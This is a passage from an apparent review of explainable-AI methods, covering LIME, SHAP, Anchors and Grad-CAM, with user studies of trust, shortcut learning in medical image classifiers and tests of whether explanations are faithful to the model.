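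The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They knew the basics of religion and were not experts in machine learning. Each saw six documents with six-word explanations from both classifiers side by side, then said which classifier would do better in the real world. The researchers produced the explanations with either LIME or a greedy method and chose the documents either with SP-LIME or at random, with 100 participants for each of the four combinations. Participants were good at finding the better classifier in all four, and best when the researchers used LIME and SP-LIME. Most wrote that one classifier clearly used more meaningful words.

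The experiment compared kinds of explanation with each other. No group judged the classifiers from the documents and predictions alone, and no group saw the accuracy figures. We can infer from the table above that explanations were a better guide than test accuracy, because a person who chose by test accuracy would have been wrong, but the researchers did not observe anyone choosing that way.

They also asked whether such users could repair the worse classifier. Ten crowd workers each read ten explanations, each containing ten words, and marked the words that the classifier should ignore. The researchers deleted each worker's marked words and retrained, which produced ten new classifiers. Five new people then worked on each of these, producing 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250. Each round took a person 3.6 minutes on average.

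Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know that the web pages existed. Later workers made up for the first person's bad word choices. Workers removed about 200 words along each path when SP-LIME chose the documents, compared with 157 when the documents were random, and SP-LIME's choices led to better classifiers. The workers largely agreed on which words to remove, and 174 of the 200 were each selected by at least half of them.

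Both experiments suited their participants. People need no training to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, and a programmer can delete a word from a text. An X-ray's exposure is harder to recognise as a bad reason for a prediction, and harder to remove.

### Huskies and wolves

In the paper's best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

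The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which for the misclassified husky showed patches of snow, and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read each student's answers and decided by majority whether the student had named snow or the background as a possible feature.

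| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The researchers acknowledged that the sample was small. How much this matters depends on how many students changed their minds in each direction, which the totals don't show. If seven students lost trust and nobody gained it, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 1.6% of the time, assuming changes in either direction were equally likely. If all ten who had trusted the classifier stopped, and three others started, the figure is about 9%. The result for snow is firmer. Even in the least favourable case, with 15 students gaining the insight and two losing it, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

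The lack of a control group is a more serious weakness. Every student answered the questions twice, and by the second time they had looked at the photographs for longer. Twelve had already thought of snow the first time, and some of the others might have noticed it on a second look or taken the repeated question as a hint that something was wrong. A group that saw the same photographs again without explanations would have shown how much of the change came from LIME.

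The explanations at least seem to have described the model accurately. Van Busschbach (2023), in *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, rebuilt a similar classifier from 20 training photographs and found that LIME again marked snowy areas as the reason for "wolf". But the explanations were volatile and depended heavily on the sampling settings. The experiment had no participants, so it provides no evidence about trust.

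Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, included a control condition in which participants saw only predictions. The husky study had no such control. The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, judged classifiers of dog breeds and rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to recommend each for use. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group that the model might rely on spurious signals and gave the other group no warning. Without the warning, none of the explanation methods helped people detect that a model relied on a spurious signal. With the warning, only one method helped, and only when the signal was visible. That method measures how far a prediction depends on a concept that the user has named beforehand, so the user must already suspect a particular signal.

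Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME, and their shortcuts (a small tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background) may be harder to spot than a field of snow. But their result makes it risky to generalise from the husky experiment. They also ran technical tests on hand and knee X-rays. In one, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that a model would learn the tag instead of the bones. Heat maps could reveal a visible tag to someone who knew to look for it, but they could also highlight shortcuts in models that did not rely on them, raising false alarms about sound models.

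### Accurate models and wrong explanations

The husky study supports the conclusion that seeing an explanation that exposed a bad model lowered people's trust in it. The crowd workers' choices fit this, since most preferred the model with the more sensible reasons, which was also the better model.

The paper does not show that wrong explanations lower clinicians' trust in accurate models. Testing this would require clinicians, a model that is accurate on their patients, and a comparison between good and poor explanations of the same predictions. The husky study paired a bad model with a good explanation, which correctly showed that the model relied on snow. The greedy explanations in the crowd-worker experiment were probably less faithful than LIME's, but the researchers measured which of two classifiers people preferred, not whether a poor explanation lowered their trust in a classifier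 that deserved it.

The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but its explanations listed absurd words, and people who saw them lost trust in it. The explanations had low alignment but high faithfulness, because the model really did rely on those words. Its accuracy was high because the same words also worked on the held-out posts. On the web pages, where the words no longer helped, accuracy was 57.3%. The 94% figure can therefore make it seem, wrongly, that a bad explanation led people to distrust an accurate model.

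The husky classifier's score of eight out of ten is misleading in a similar way. The researchers chose the photographs, and in eight of them the animal and the background matched the pattern from training. On ten photographs of wolves in grass, the same classifier would have been wrong every time. Retellings can strengthen the impression that this was a good model with a strange explanation. A University of California, Irvine (UCI) report on a talk by Singh describes a "seemingly accurate classifier" that one of his students had built in a few hours and that turned out to recognise snow. The report does not mention that the researchers had trained it to do so.

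A model's accuracy also depends on where it is used. For sorting more posts from the same newsgroups, the first text classifier would be the better choice even though it relies on headers, and distrusting it would be a mistake. The crowd workers were right to reject it because they were asked how the classifiers would perform in the real world.

The doctor and the flu patient appear only in a diagram of how an explanation might help. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that a doctor is clearly better placed to decide with an intelligible explanation, but they did not test this with doctors. Their other medical example, a dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to predict the diagnosis, is also an argument about what an explanation would reveal. They listed medicine among the fields they hoped to investigate later. Other researchers took up the question of whether doctors reject a correct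 prediction because its explanation is poor.

### Shortcuts in medical image classifiers

The husky classifier's fault was deliberate, but medical researchers have produced classifiers with the same fault by accident. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, there were few X-rays of infected patients, so several research groups combined images from separate sources. DeGrave and colleagues copied this approach to study the resulting classifiers. They took 408 X-rays of 262 patients with COVID-19 from scientific publications and websites, and took images without COVID-19 from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the lettering, therefore perfectly separated the images with COVID-19 from those without it, as snow separated the wolves from the huskies.

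The classifiers did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the loss. Simpler models did no better, and counting Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19 on their X-rays didn't help either. They also trained classifiers on the Spanish images, where the sick and healthy patients came from the same region, and these classifiers lost performance on the original set of images.

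Their tests with edited images indicate how strong the shortcuts were. In one pair of X-rays, swapping the corner letters multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the healthy patient and divided them by about 280 for the infected one. (The odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease.) Moving a healthy patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image multiplied the odds by about 700.

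The classifiers may have detected some signs of the disease. The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, and when DeGrave and colleagues trained another network to make healthy X-rays look infected, it changed the lungs as well as the letters and the edges of the image. They concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the classifiers' performance.

This case supports Ribeiro and colleagues' idea that explanations can expose a bad model, but the people using the explanations were researchers looking for faults, and they confirmed their suspicions by experiment. In an account by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), one of the researchers warned that a system might seem to work well on a handful of X-rays and that problems become clear only over many images. A doctor who sees one explanation with each patient is less able to notice a pattern.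 The harm was probably limited. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent, although several hospitals had installed at least one of them, perhaps only for research.

A network can find a usable pattern even where there is no medical reason for one. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes how Hill and colleagues trained a network to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoid eating refried beans. The network was moderately accurate and came with saliency maps.

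Heat maps are also poorly suited to finding some faults, because they show which parts of an image affect a model's output but not which features of those parts matter. This is a particular problem for skin lesions, where colour, texture and pattern overlap. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues therefore used a different method to audit five skin cancer classifiers, two of which were smartphone apps. For each photograph, they generated two altered versions, one that the classifier rated benign and one that it rated malignant. Two dermatologists, who did not know which was which, recorded how the versions differed. Over thousands of images, the most frequent difference was darker pigment in the lesion, a feature that dermatologists use themselves. But the classifiers also responded to the texture of the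 surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. None of the five performed satisfactorily on the only set of images that did not overlap with any of their training data.

A careful doctor might make some of the same mistakes. According to the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), a classifier sometimes classified a harmless lesion as malignant because it was dark, and a dermatologist would probably have biopsied such a lesion to be safe. Other mistakes came from hair or from pink skin around the lesion, and lighting can cause that pinkness.

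Newer chest X-ray models also rely on shortcuts. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study of six models trained on images and text, all of which did better on X-rays with chest drains than on those without. The gap was small in their own tests of MedCLIP, where the AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

A model can use signs of one disease as a shortcut for predicting another. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add a single finding, such as fluid in the lungs, to X-rays that had shown no disease. They then ran the edited images through four publicly available models that each predict several diseases. Adding one finding changed the models' predictions for all the others. With one model, ElixrB, the typical X-ray moved up 58 to 75 percentiles in the ranking for pneumonia or fluid in the lungs. The models seem to have partly learned to rate every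 disease as more likely when a patient looks sick.

Some of these increases may have been correct. Radiologists who examined the edited images saw that, for most findings, the generator had enlarged the heart in 35% to 50% of cases, though the edit did not call for it. That could justify a higher prediction for an enlarged heart, but it is a less convincing reason for a higher prediction of a hernia.

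Cooke and colleagues then trained a new model on both real and edited X-rays and compared it with an existing model trained on X-rays from the same US hospital. On held-out images from that hospital, the new model had an AUC for pneumonia of 0.746, compared with 0.678 for the existing model. The improvement was smaller on images from Spain, from 0.664 to 0.675. The new model relied much less on unrelated findings. However, each edited image had only one added finding, and the model tended to underestimate the probability of a disease when the patient also had another.

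## The methods that followed LIME and how faithful they are

Grad-CAM, which produces heat maps, and SHAP are now more common than LIME in studies where clinicians evaluate explanations of image classifiers. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 such studies. Grad-CAM appeared in 20, SHAP in nine and LIME in six. Fewer studies used explanations made of rules, similar cases or clinical concepts.

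### SHAP

SHAP stands for "Shapley additive explanations". Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, designed it to explain one prediction at a time by giving each feature a weight, as LIME does. The weights come from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players, and the model's output is what they share out. The share of feature i is

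φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [|S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

F is the set of all features, S is any group of features that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. f(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present, so the second bracket is the amount that feature i adds to the group. The first bracket is the chance that exactly the features in S come before i when all the features arrive one at a time in random order. The share is the average amount that feature i adds across all possible orders.

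In the flu example, the natural baseline is a record with none of the three entries, which the model scores at 0.30. Sneezing can join four different groups:

| Entries already present | Output before | Output with sneezing | Increase | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 1/3 |
| Headache | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 1/6 |
| No fatigue | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1/6 |
| Headache, no fatigue | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 1/3 |

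The weighted average of the increases for sneezing is 0.35. The same calculation gives 0.20 for headache and −0.15 for no fatigue. Sneezing and headache each get half of the 0.20 that the model adds when both are present. The three shares sum to 0.40, which is 0.70 − 0.30. A doctor would typically see a chart that starts at 0.30, goes up by 0.35 and 0.20, goes down by 0.15, and ends at the patient's 0.70.

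LIME gave the same three weights when all copies counted equally, but a constant of 0.25 instead of 0.30. The weights would also differ if the model had a term that required all three entries at once. SHAP would give each entry a third of that term, and LIME would give each a quarter.

Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values if the kernel changes. For M features, a copy in which k of them are present gets the weight

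(M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or M, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly on the baseline and on the patient. In between, it favours copies with very few or very many features. With ten features, a copy that has one of them counts 70 times as much as a copy that has five.

They also proved that this is the only additive explanation with all three of the following properties. "Local accuracy" means that the baseline and the shares add up to the prediction. "Missingness" means that an absent feature gets a share of zero. "Consistency" means that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every group of features, its share does not fall.

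### What the sum guarantees

Local accuracy guarantees that the shares add up to the difference between the baseline and the prediction. A feature's share can still differ from the effect of removing that feature. Sneezing has a share of 0.35, but the model's output would fall by 0.45 if this patient were not sneezing. Local accuracy also allows splits that are not sensible, such as one that assigns all 0.40 to headache, which is why Lundberg and Lee needed the other properties.

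Even correct Shapley values can hide how a model works. In the earlier example of two drugs, a patient on both scores 0.2, the same as a patient on neither. Whichever drug the calculation adds first raises the score by 0.6, and the second lowers it by 0.6, so each drug's average share is zero. These shares add up exactly, so a user doesn't see the poor fit that could have warned them with LIME.

The shares also depend on the baseline, so two explanations of the same score can differ and both be correct. Suppose that SHAP compares the flu patient with a population in which half of the people have each entry, independently of the others. The population's average score is 0.45, and the shares become 0.20 for sneezing, 0.125 for headache and −0.075 for no fatigue. These add up to 0.25, the difference between the patient's score of 0.70 and the average.

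Most models cannot run with a blood test missing, so Lundberg and Lee defined f(S) as the model's average output over cases that share the known values. That average is hard to estimate, so common versions of SHAP treat the features as independent, which can produce the same unrealistic patients as LIME's random copies. For a linear model, this assumption makes a feature's share equal to its coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the average. For the 62-year-old in the earlier example, the share for age is 0.01 × (62 − 60) = 0.02, whereas LIME's weight depended on the number of bins.

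None of this shows whether the prediction is right. If a model has wrongly learned that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia, SHAP can accurately attribute a lower predicted risk to asthma.

### Anchors

Anchors explains a prediction with an if-then rule. It looks for a short list of features that almost always fixes the model's answer, whatever the other features are. A rule's precision is how often the model gives the original answer for altered copies of the case that still satisfy the rule.

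Suppose the flu model predicts "flu" whenever the probability is at least 50%. Four versions of the record include sneezing, and three of them score above 50%, so the rule "if sneezing, then flu" has a precision of 75%. The two versions with both sneezing and headache score 70% and 85%, so adding headache raises the precision to 100%. The doctor would see the rule "if sneezing and headache, then flu".

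The rule shows that the two symptoms work together, which separate weights do not. But it omits the evidence against flu and does not show how close the case was to the threshold. A precision of 100% means only that the model always predicts flu for such records, not that the patients have it. Anchors is rare in studies with clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues found it in one of the 51.

### Grad-CAM

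*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a way to make saliency maps from the internal layers of a convolutional network, a type of neural network that searches an image for many small patterns. The last convolutional layer consists of coarse grids, called channels, each recording where one pattern occurs. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a network that converts an X-ray of 320 × 320 pixels into 1,024 channels of 10 × 10 cells.

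Grad-CAM needs the image, the network and the diagnosis to explain. It first finds how much the score for that diagnosis would rise if each cell's value rose slightly, which is the gradient. The average gradient over a channel becomes the channel's weight:

αₖ = (1/HW) Σ ∂z/∂Aₖ(u, v)

Here z is the score before the network converts it to a probability, Aₖ(u, v) is the value of channel k at row u and column v, and H and W are the grid's height and width. The map is then

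L(u, v) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(u, v))

The software stretches this small grid over the X-ray and colours it, usually with red for the highest values.

Suppose a network has two channels with weights of 0.5 and −1. A cell with the values 3 and 1 gets 0.5 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 0.5 and is highlighted. A cell with the values 1 and 2 gets −1.5, which Grad-CAM replaces with zero. A blank area may therefore have had no influence or have counted against the diagnosis.

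Some networks end by averaging each channel and taking a weighted sum. In these networks, before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, the cells of its map add up exactly to the diagnosis score minus a constant, apart from a scaling factor. This resembles SHAP's sum and has the same limit, because parts of the image also contribute strongly to the score when a confident diagnosis is false, so the map is strong in that case too.

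### Prototypes, similar cases and concepts

Some classifiers have the explanation built in. ProtoPNet learns typical image patches, called prototypes, for each diagnosis. It compares regions of a new image with these prototypes and calculates the diagnosis from the similarity scores, so the explanation doesn't require a separate approximation afterwards. The clinician sees a region of the patient's image next to the prototype it resembles. But the network measures similarity with its own internal features, so it might match two patches because of their brightness when a doctor thinks they look alike because of their shape.

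Some methods also explain a black box's predictions with cases. Influence functions estimate how a prediction would change if a particular training case had been left out, and the clinician sees the most influential cases. A counterfactual is the smallest change to the input that would reverse the prediction. For the flu patient, removing either sneezing or headache would be enough, since the probability would drop to 0.25 without sneezing and 0.40 without headache.

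Concept methods explain predictions in terms that clinicians already know. A concept bottleneck model first predicts findings, such as "opacity" or "fluid", and then predicts the diagnosis from those findings alone. The clinician sees the findings and how much each contributed to the diagnosis, but not how the model arrived at them. The model could detect "opacity" from the metal token in the corner of the image and still report it as "opacity". TCAV explains a black-box model that has already been trained. The user supplies examples of a concept, and TCAV measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to that concept.

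*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) took a simpler approach to chest X-rays. The model cuts the image into 64 squares, scores each square separately, and averages the scores. The map shows these scores directly. In an ordinary network, a cell in the last layer may draw on a much larger area of the image than the square it covers on the map. MedicalPatchNet had an AUC of 0.907, compared with 0.908 for a standard network with the same components, so scoring the squares separately barely reduced overall accuracy. However, the model cannot directly compare distant parts of the image, for example to judge the width of the heart against the width of the chest, and the map does not show what the model responded to within a square.

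### Can a post hoc explanation be faithful?

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that a post hoc explanation of a black box can never be fully faithful. If an understandable model matched the black box in every respect, users could read that model instead, and there would be no black box left to explain. This argument is sound for complete explanations, but an explanation can be accurate about one aspect of a prediction and leave out the rest. For example, a heat map that correctly marks a metal token omits nearly everything about the network, but it is enough to show that the network is using the token as a shortcut.

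It is hard to tell whether a particular explanation is accurate, because nobody can read the model to check. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) proposed a measure called the F-score (unrelated to the F1 score). It is the share of altered copies of the input on which the surrogate's and the model's outputs agree within a tolerance the user chooses.

In the flu example, this choice changes which method scores higher. The equally weighted LIME surrogate is wrong by 0.05 on all eight records. A surrogate built from the SHAP shares and the constant 0.30 is exactly right on four records and wrong by 0.10 on the other four. With a tolerance of 0.01, SHAP scores 0.5 and LIME scores 0. With a tolerance of 0.06, SHAP still scores 0.5, but LIME scores 1.

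### Maps of broken networks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested saliency methods by deliberately erasing what a network had learned. If a map stays the same afterwards, it cannot have been showing what the network learned.

In one test, they replaced the network's parameters with random values, layer by layer, starting from the output. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. The tests used photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, but no medical images.

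Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed considerably in both tests, as they should. Guided Backprop, a gradient method that discards negative values as it traces influence back through the network, gave almost identical maps however many layers were random, as did a combination of Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM. With two other methods, the pattern of positive and negative values disappeared, but a bird in the photograph was still recognisable in the map, so a person might have taken it for a genuine explanation.

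Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without using any classifier. Its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. Such a map could outline a tumour whether the classifier was accurate or had learned nothing. With the accurate classifier, the doctor would have a correct prediction and a sensible-looking map that was unrelated to that prediction.

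*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the parameter test depends on the images used. When images contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backprop passed, because its maps marked the relevant object and differed visibly from those of a random network. The results probably differ because almost any map will fall on the object when an image has only one. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed.

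Passing the parameter test is not strong evidence for a method, either. Chapagai and colleagues repeated the test on their two chest X-ray models. Grad-CAM passed, because randomising the final layer left almost no correlation between the old and new maps (0.03 for one model and −0.13 for the other). But the maps were still poor guides to the disease and to the models' errors.

### Removing the highlighted areas

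Another test removes the parts of the image that a map ranks highest. If the map is faithful, the network's confidence should fall quickly. The reverse test starts with an empty image and restores the highest-ranked parts first, and confidence should rise quickly if the map is faithful.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) applied both tests to a breast MRI classifier, using 116 test scans. They removed patches in steps of 5% and measured the area under the confidence curve, where a lower score means confidence fell faster. They removed patches in several ways, such as painting them black or making the network ignore them altogether, which is possible because the network was a transformer.

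| Order of removal | Patches painted black | Patches ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |

With black patches, none of the methods did much better than removing patches at random, and HiResCAM did slightly worse. When the network ignored the patches instead, every method was clearly better than random. A developer who used only black patches might have concluded that all the maps were worthless. The methods probably did poorly in that test because black squares look like nothing in the training data and disturb the network wherever they are. The same objection applies to LIME's greyed-out superpixels.

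The order of the best two methods also depended on the test. They tied on the full curve when the network ignored the patches, but Gradient Attention Rollout was ahead over the first 30% of removals and Grad-CAM was ahead when patches were restored. In scans with a malignant tumour, most of the methods marked the tumour but their scores differed widely, so an explanation's appearance was not a reliable guide to its faithfulness. The classifier was right on only 57% of scans. This does not invalidate the test, because an explanation can be faithful to a model that is often wrong, but the ranking might change for a better model.

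### Comparison with radiologists' markings

Most evaluations of medical heat maps test whether the map marks the disease, rather than whether it is faithful to the classifier. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods with radiologists on ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group of three marked the same X-rays for comparison. The classifier averaged the outputs of 30 networks.

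One measure was overlap, the area that both the map and the reference cover divided by the total area they cover together. Another was the hit rate, which is how often the map's brightest point lies inside the reference outline. A map can do well on one and badly on the other. In one X-ray with fluid around the lung, the overlap was only 0.078, but the brightest point was a hit.

Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its hit rate was still 29% worse on average than the radiologists', and 66% worse for lung lesions. The comparison included only X-rays on which the classifier had correctly detected the finding, so wrong predictions do not explain the gap. On the overlap measure, Grad-CAM scored higher than the radiologists for two findings, collapsed areas of lung (atelectasis) and consolidation.

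The classifier detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, one of its best results, but the brightest point of the map fell on the device only 36% of the time. A radiologist who judged the classifier by its maps would have badly underestimated how well it detected these devices.

Localisation was worst for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Saporta and colleagues suspected that the maps' coarse grid partly caused this. On an X-ray of 2,000 × 2,000 pixels, each cell of a 14 × 14 map is about 143 pixels wide, which may be wider than the lesion.

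Explanations of newer networks still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. On 520 findings from the same collection of X-rays, Chapagai and colleagues reported a hit rate of 0.888 for radiologists, 0.575 for Grad-CAM on a convolutional network, and 0.381 for Grad-CAM on a transformer. MedicalPatchNet reached an average hit rate of 0.485, compared with 0.376 for Grad-CAM on the standard network.

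Other tasks have given better results. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reported an average overlap of 0.72 between Grad-CAM and radiologists' outlines over 912 CT images, and a hit rate of 0.91. Clinicians who reviewed 100 heat maps from *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray model, found that 95% at least partly matched the area where they expected the abnormality. But all 100 maps came from correct predictions, so the review could not show whether wrong predictions had worse maps.

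Chapagai and colleagues did test that. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest by dividing the share of the map's total value that fell inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. An evenly spread map scores 1. They then checked whether this score could separate the convolutional network's correct positive findings from its false alarms, and compared it with the network's own confidence. The figures are AUCs.

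| Hospital | Grad-CAM's concentration on the chest | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, where the network was trained | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Stanford | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Two hospitals in Hanoi | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The maps were informative only in Hanoi, and much of that result probably came from the mix of diseases there. Adding the map score to an error detector based on confidence never raised its AUC by more than 0.011 at any site, for either network. But the score is crude, because a map centred on the wrong lung does as well as one centred on the lesion. Comparing the maps more precisely with the location of the disease might have found more errors, but a clinician would have to do this without knowing where the disease is or whether there is any.

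### Different methods, different explanations

Two methods can also contradict each other about the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods, mostly at technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 often saw them disagree. They rarely cared about differences in the values, since 24 thought values from different methods were not comparable. They counted it as a disagreement when the methods listed different top features, ranked them differently, or differed on whether a feature counted for or against the prediction.

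Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is

|top(A, k) ∩ top(B, k)| / k

where top(A, k) is the set of the k most important features in explanation A. If two methods each list five symptoms and have three in common, the agreement is 3/5, or 0.6. If only one of the three has the same place in both lists, the rank agreement is 0.2. When the researchers tested six methods on four datasets, the methods often disagreed.

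They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The study did not include doctors, but there is little reason to expect them to find the choice easier.

How much medical heat maps disagree depends on the methods and the network. In *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a study of tuberculosis signs on chest X-rays, Grad-CAM and XRAI mostly marked similar regions, though these occasionally differed in how large or severe they appeared. Chapagai and colleagues compared how strongly maps from Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME concentrated on the chest. For the convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP correlated well (0.66 to 0.79), but LIME correlated with them at only 0.06 to 0.45. For the transformer,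 LIME and SHAP correlated better with each other (0.51 to 0.62) than with Grad-CAM (0.08 to 0.22). The best method for one network may therefore be a poor choice for another.

Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. In the flu example, SHAP gives sneezing 0.35 and LIME with a narrow kernel gives it 0.45, but the two methods measure different things. Methods that make the same simplifying assumptions can also agree on a wrong explanation.

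### When the map misses the lesion

A classifier may correctly detect a lung lesion while its heat map highlights the corner of the X-ray. The classifier may have used a shortcut that the map shows correctly, or it may have used the lesion and the map is wrong. Saporta and colleagues called the second case "our nightmare scenario", because a bad map might lead people to reject a working model. It is also possible that the classifier used a shortcut and the map is wrong.

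| | Map reflects the model | Map misrepresents the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model used the lesion | Map marks the lesion | Map may mark the corner |
| Model used a shortcut in the corner | Map marks the corner | Map may mark anything, even the lesion |

The last cell of the table shows that a map highlighting the lesion is ambiguous too. The table also omits some legitimate reasons why a map might miss the lesion. For instance, a collapsed lung can push the windpipe to one side, so a network that detected the collapse from the windpipe's position would be using a real sign outside the area a radiologist would outline.

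When a map misses the lesion, how much a doctor should worry depends on how often the maps are wrong. In a hypothetical set of 100 correct diagnoses, the model based 90 on the lesion and 10 on a token in the corner. The map always marks the token when the model used it, but misses the lesion in 30 of the other 90 cases. Of the 40 maps that miss the lesion, only 10 reveal a shortcut, so a doctor who rejected all 40 diagnoses would reject 30 that had a sound basis. If the map missed the lesion in only 5 of the 90 cases, 10 of the 15 misses would reveal a shortcut. A doctor looking at one patient's map does not know how often the model relies on a shortcut or how often the map misses a lesion that the model used.

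Researchers can settle the question by experiment, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the corner letters, but a doctor reading an X-ray has neither the time nor the access to the model that this requires. Developers can also deliberately produce explanations that hide a model's bias, so a reassuring explanation does not prove that the model is sound.

Models with built-in explanations reduce the ambiguity. MedicalPatchNet's map shows the scores that the model averages, so when the highest score lies outside the lesion, the error can't come from a separate explanation method. Its hit rate of 0.485 therefore suggests that the model's strongest evidence often lay outside the area where radiologists saw the disease, although the map's coarse squares may account for some of the misses.

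## When a poor explanation accompanies a correct prediction

Two experiments from 2019 tested whether a poor explanation can undermine trust in a good model, which the husky study did not test. The participants were lay people, but later experiments included doctors. Some of these experiments measured stated trust and others measured reliance.

### Lay users

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) asked people to play a social media administrator looking for offensive tweets. Of the 327 participants, 286 gave valid answers. They first labelled 15 tweets on their own, then labelled 15 "very similar" tweets, which were in fact the same ones, with a classifier's labels shown.

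The researchers built three classifiers. The best was a neural network that labelled 97% of test tweets correctly. They weakened the second, a simple model that gave each word a weight, until it was right 76% of the time. The third was a copy of the network trained on reversed labels, and it was right only 3% of the time. Each participant saw one classifier, either without explanations or with four highlighted words in every tweet. The highlighted words were either the ones that mattered most to the classifier or ones picked at random. This made nine groups of about 32 people.

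To check faithfulness, the researchers deleted everything except the highlighted words and ran the classifiers again. The classifiers repeated their original label for at least 97% of the tweets with the faithful highlights, compared with 72% to 77% with random highlights.

| Classifier's accuracy | Highlighted words | Stated trust | Wrong answers corrected after right advice | Right answers abandoned after wrong advice |
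|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 32% | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 19% | 17% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 26% | 6% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 27% | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 19% | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 33% | 11% |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 17% | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 25% | 7% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 33% | 9% |

Stated trust, the average of 19 questionnaire items, depended mostly on the classifier's accuracy. Random highlighting significantly lowered trust in the 76% accurate classifier, but faithful highlighting did not. Both kinds of highlighting lowered trust in the 97% classifier from 3.0 to 2.7. Trust in the 3% classifier was low regardless of what it highlighted.

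People who saw no highlights stated the most trust in the 97% classifier, but people who saw faithful highlights were the most likely to follow it when it was wrong (36% against 6%). This comparison is based on very few answers, because the classifier was wrong on only about one of each participant's 15 tweets. In a group of 32, those percentages are roughly eleven people and two. Papenmeier and colleagues called the behavioural results ambiguous and wanted further research to validate the measure.

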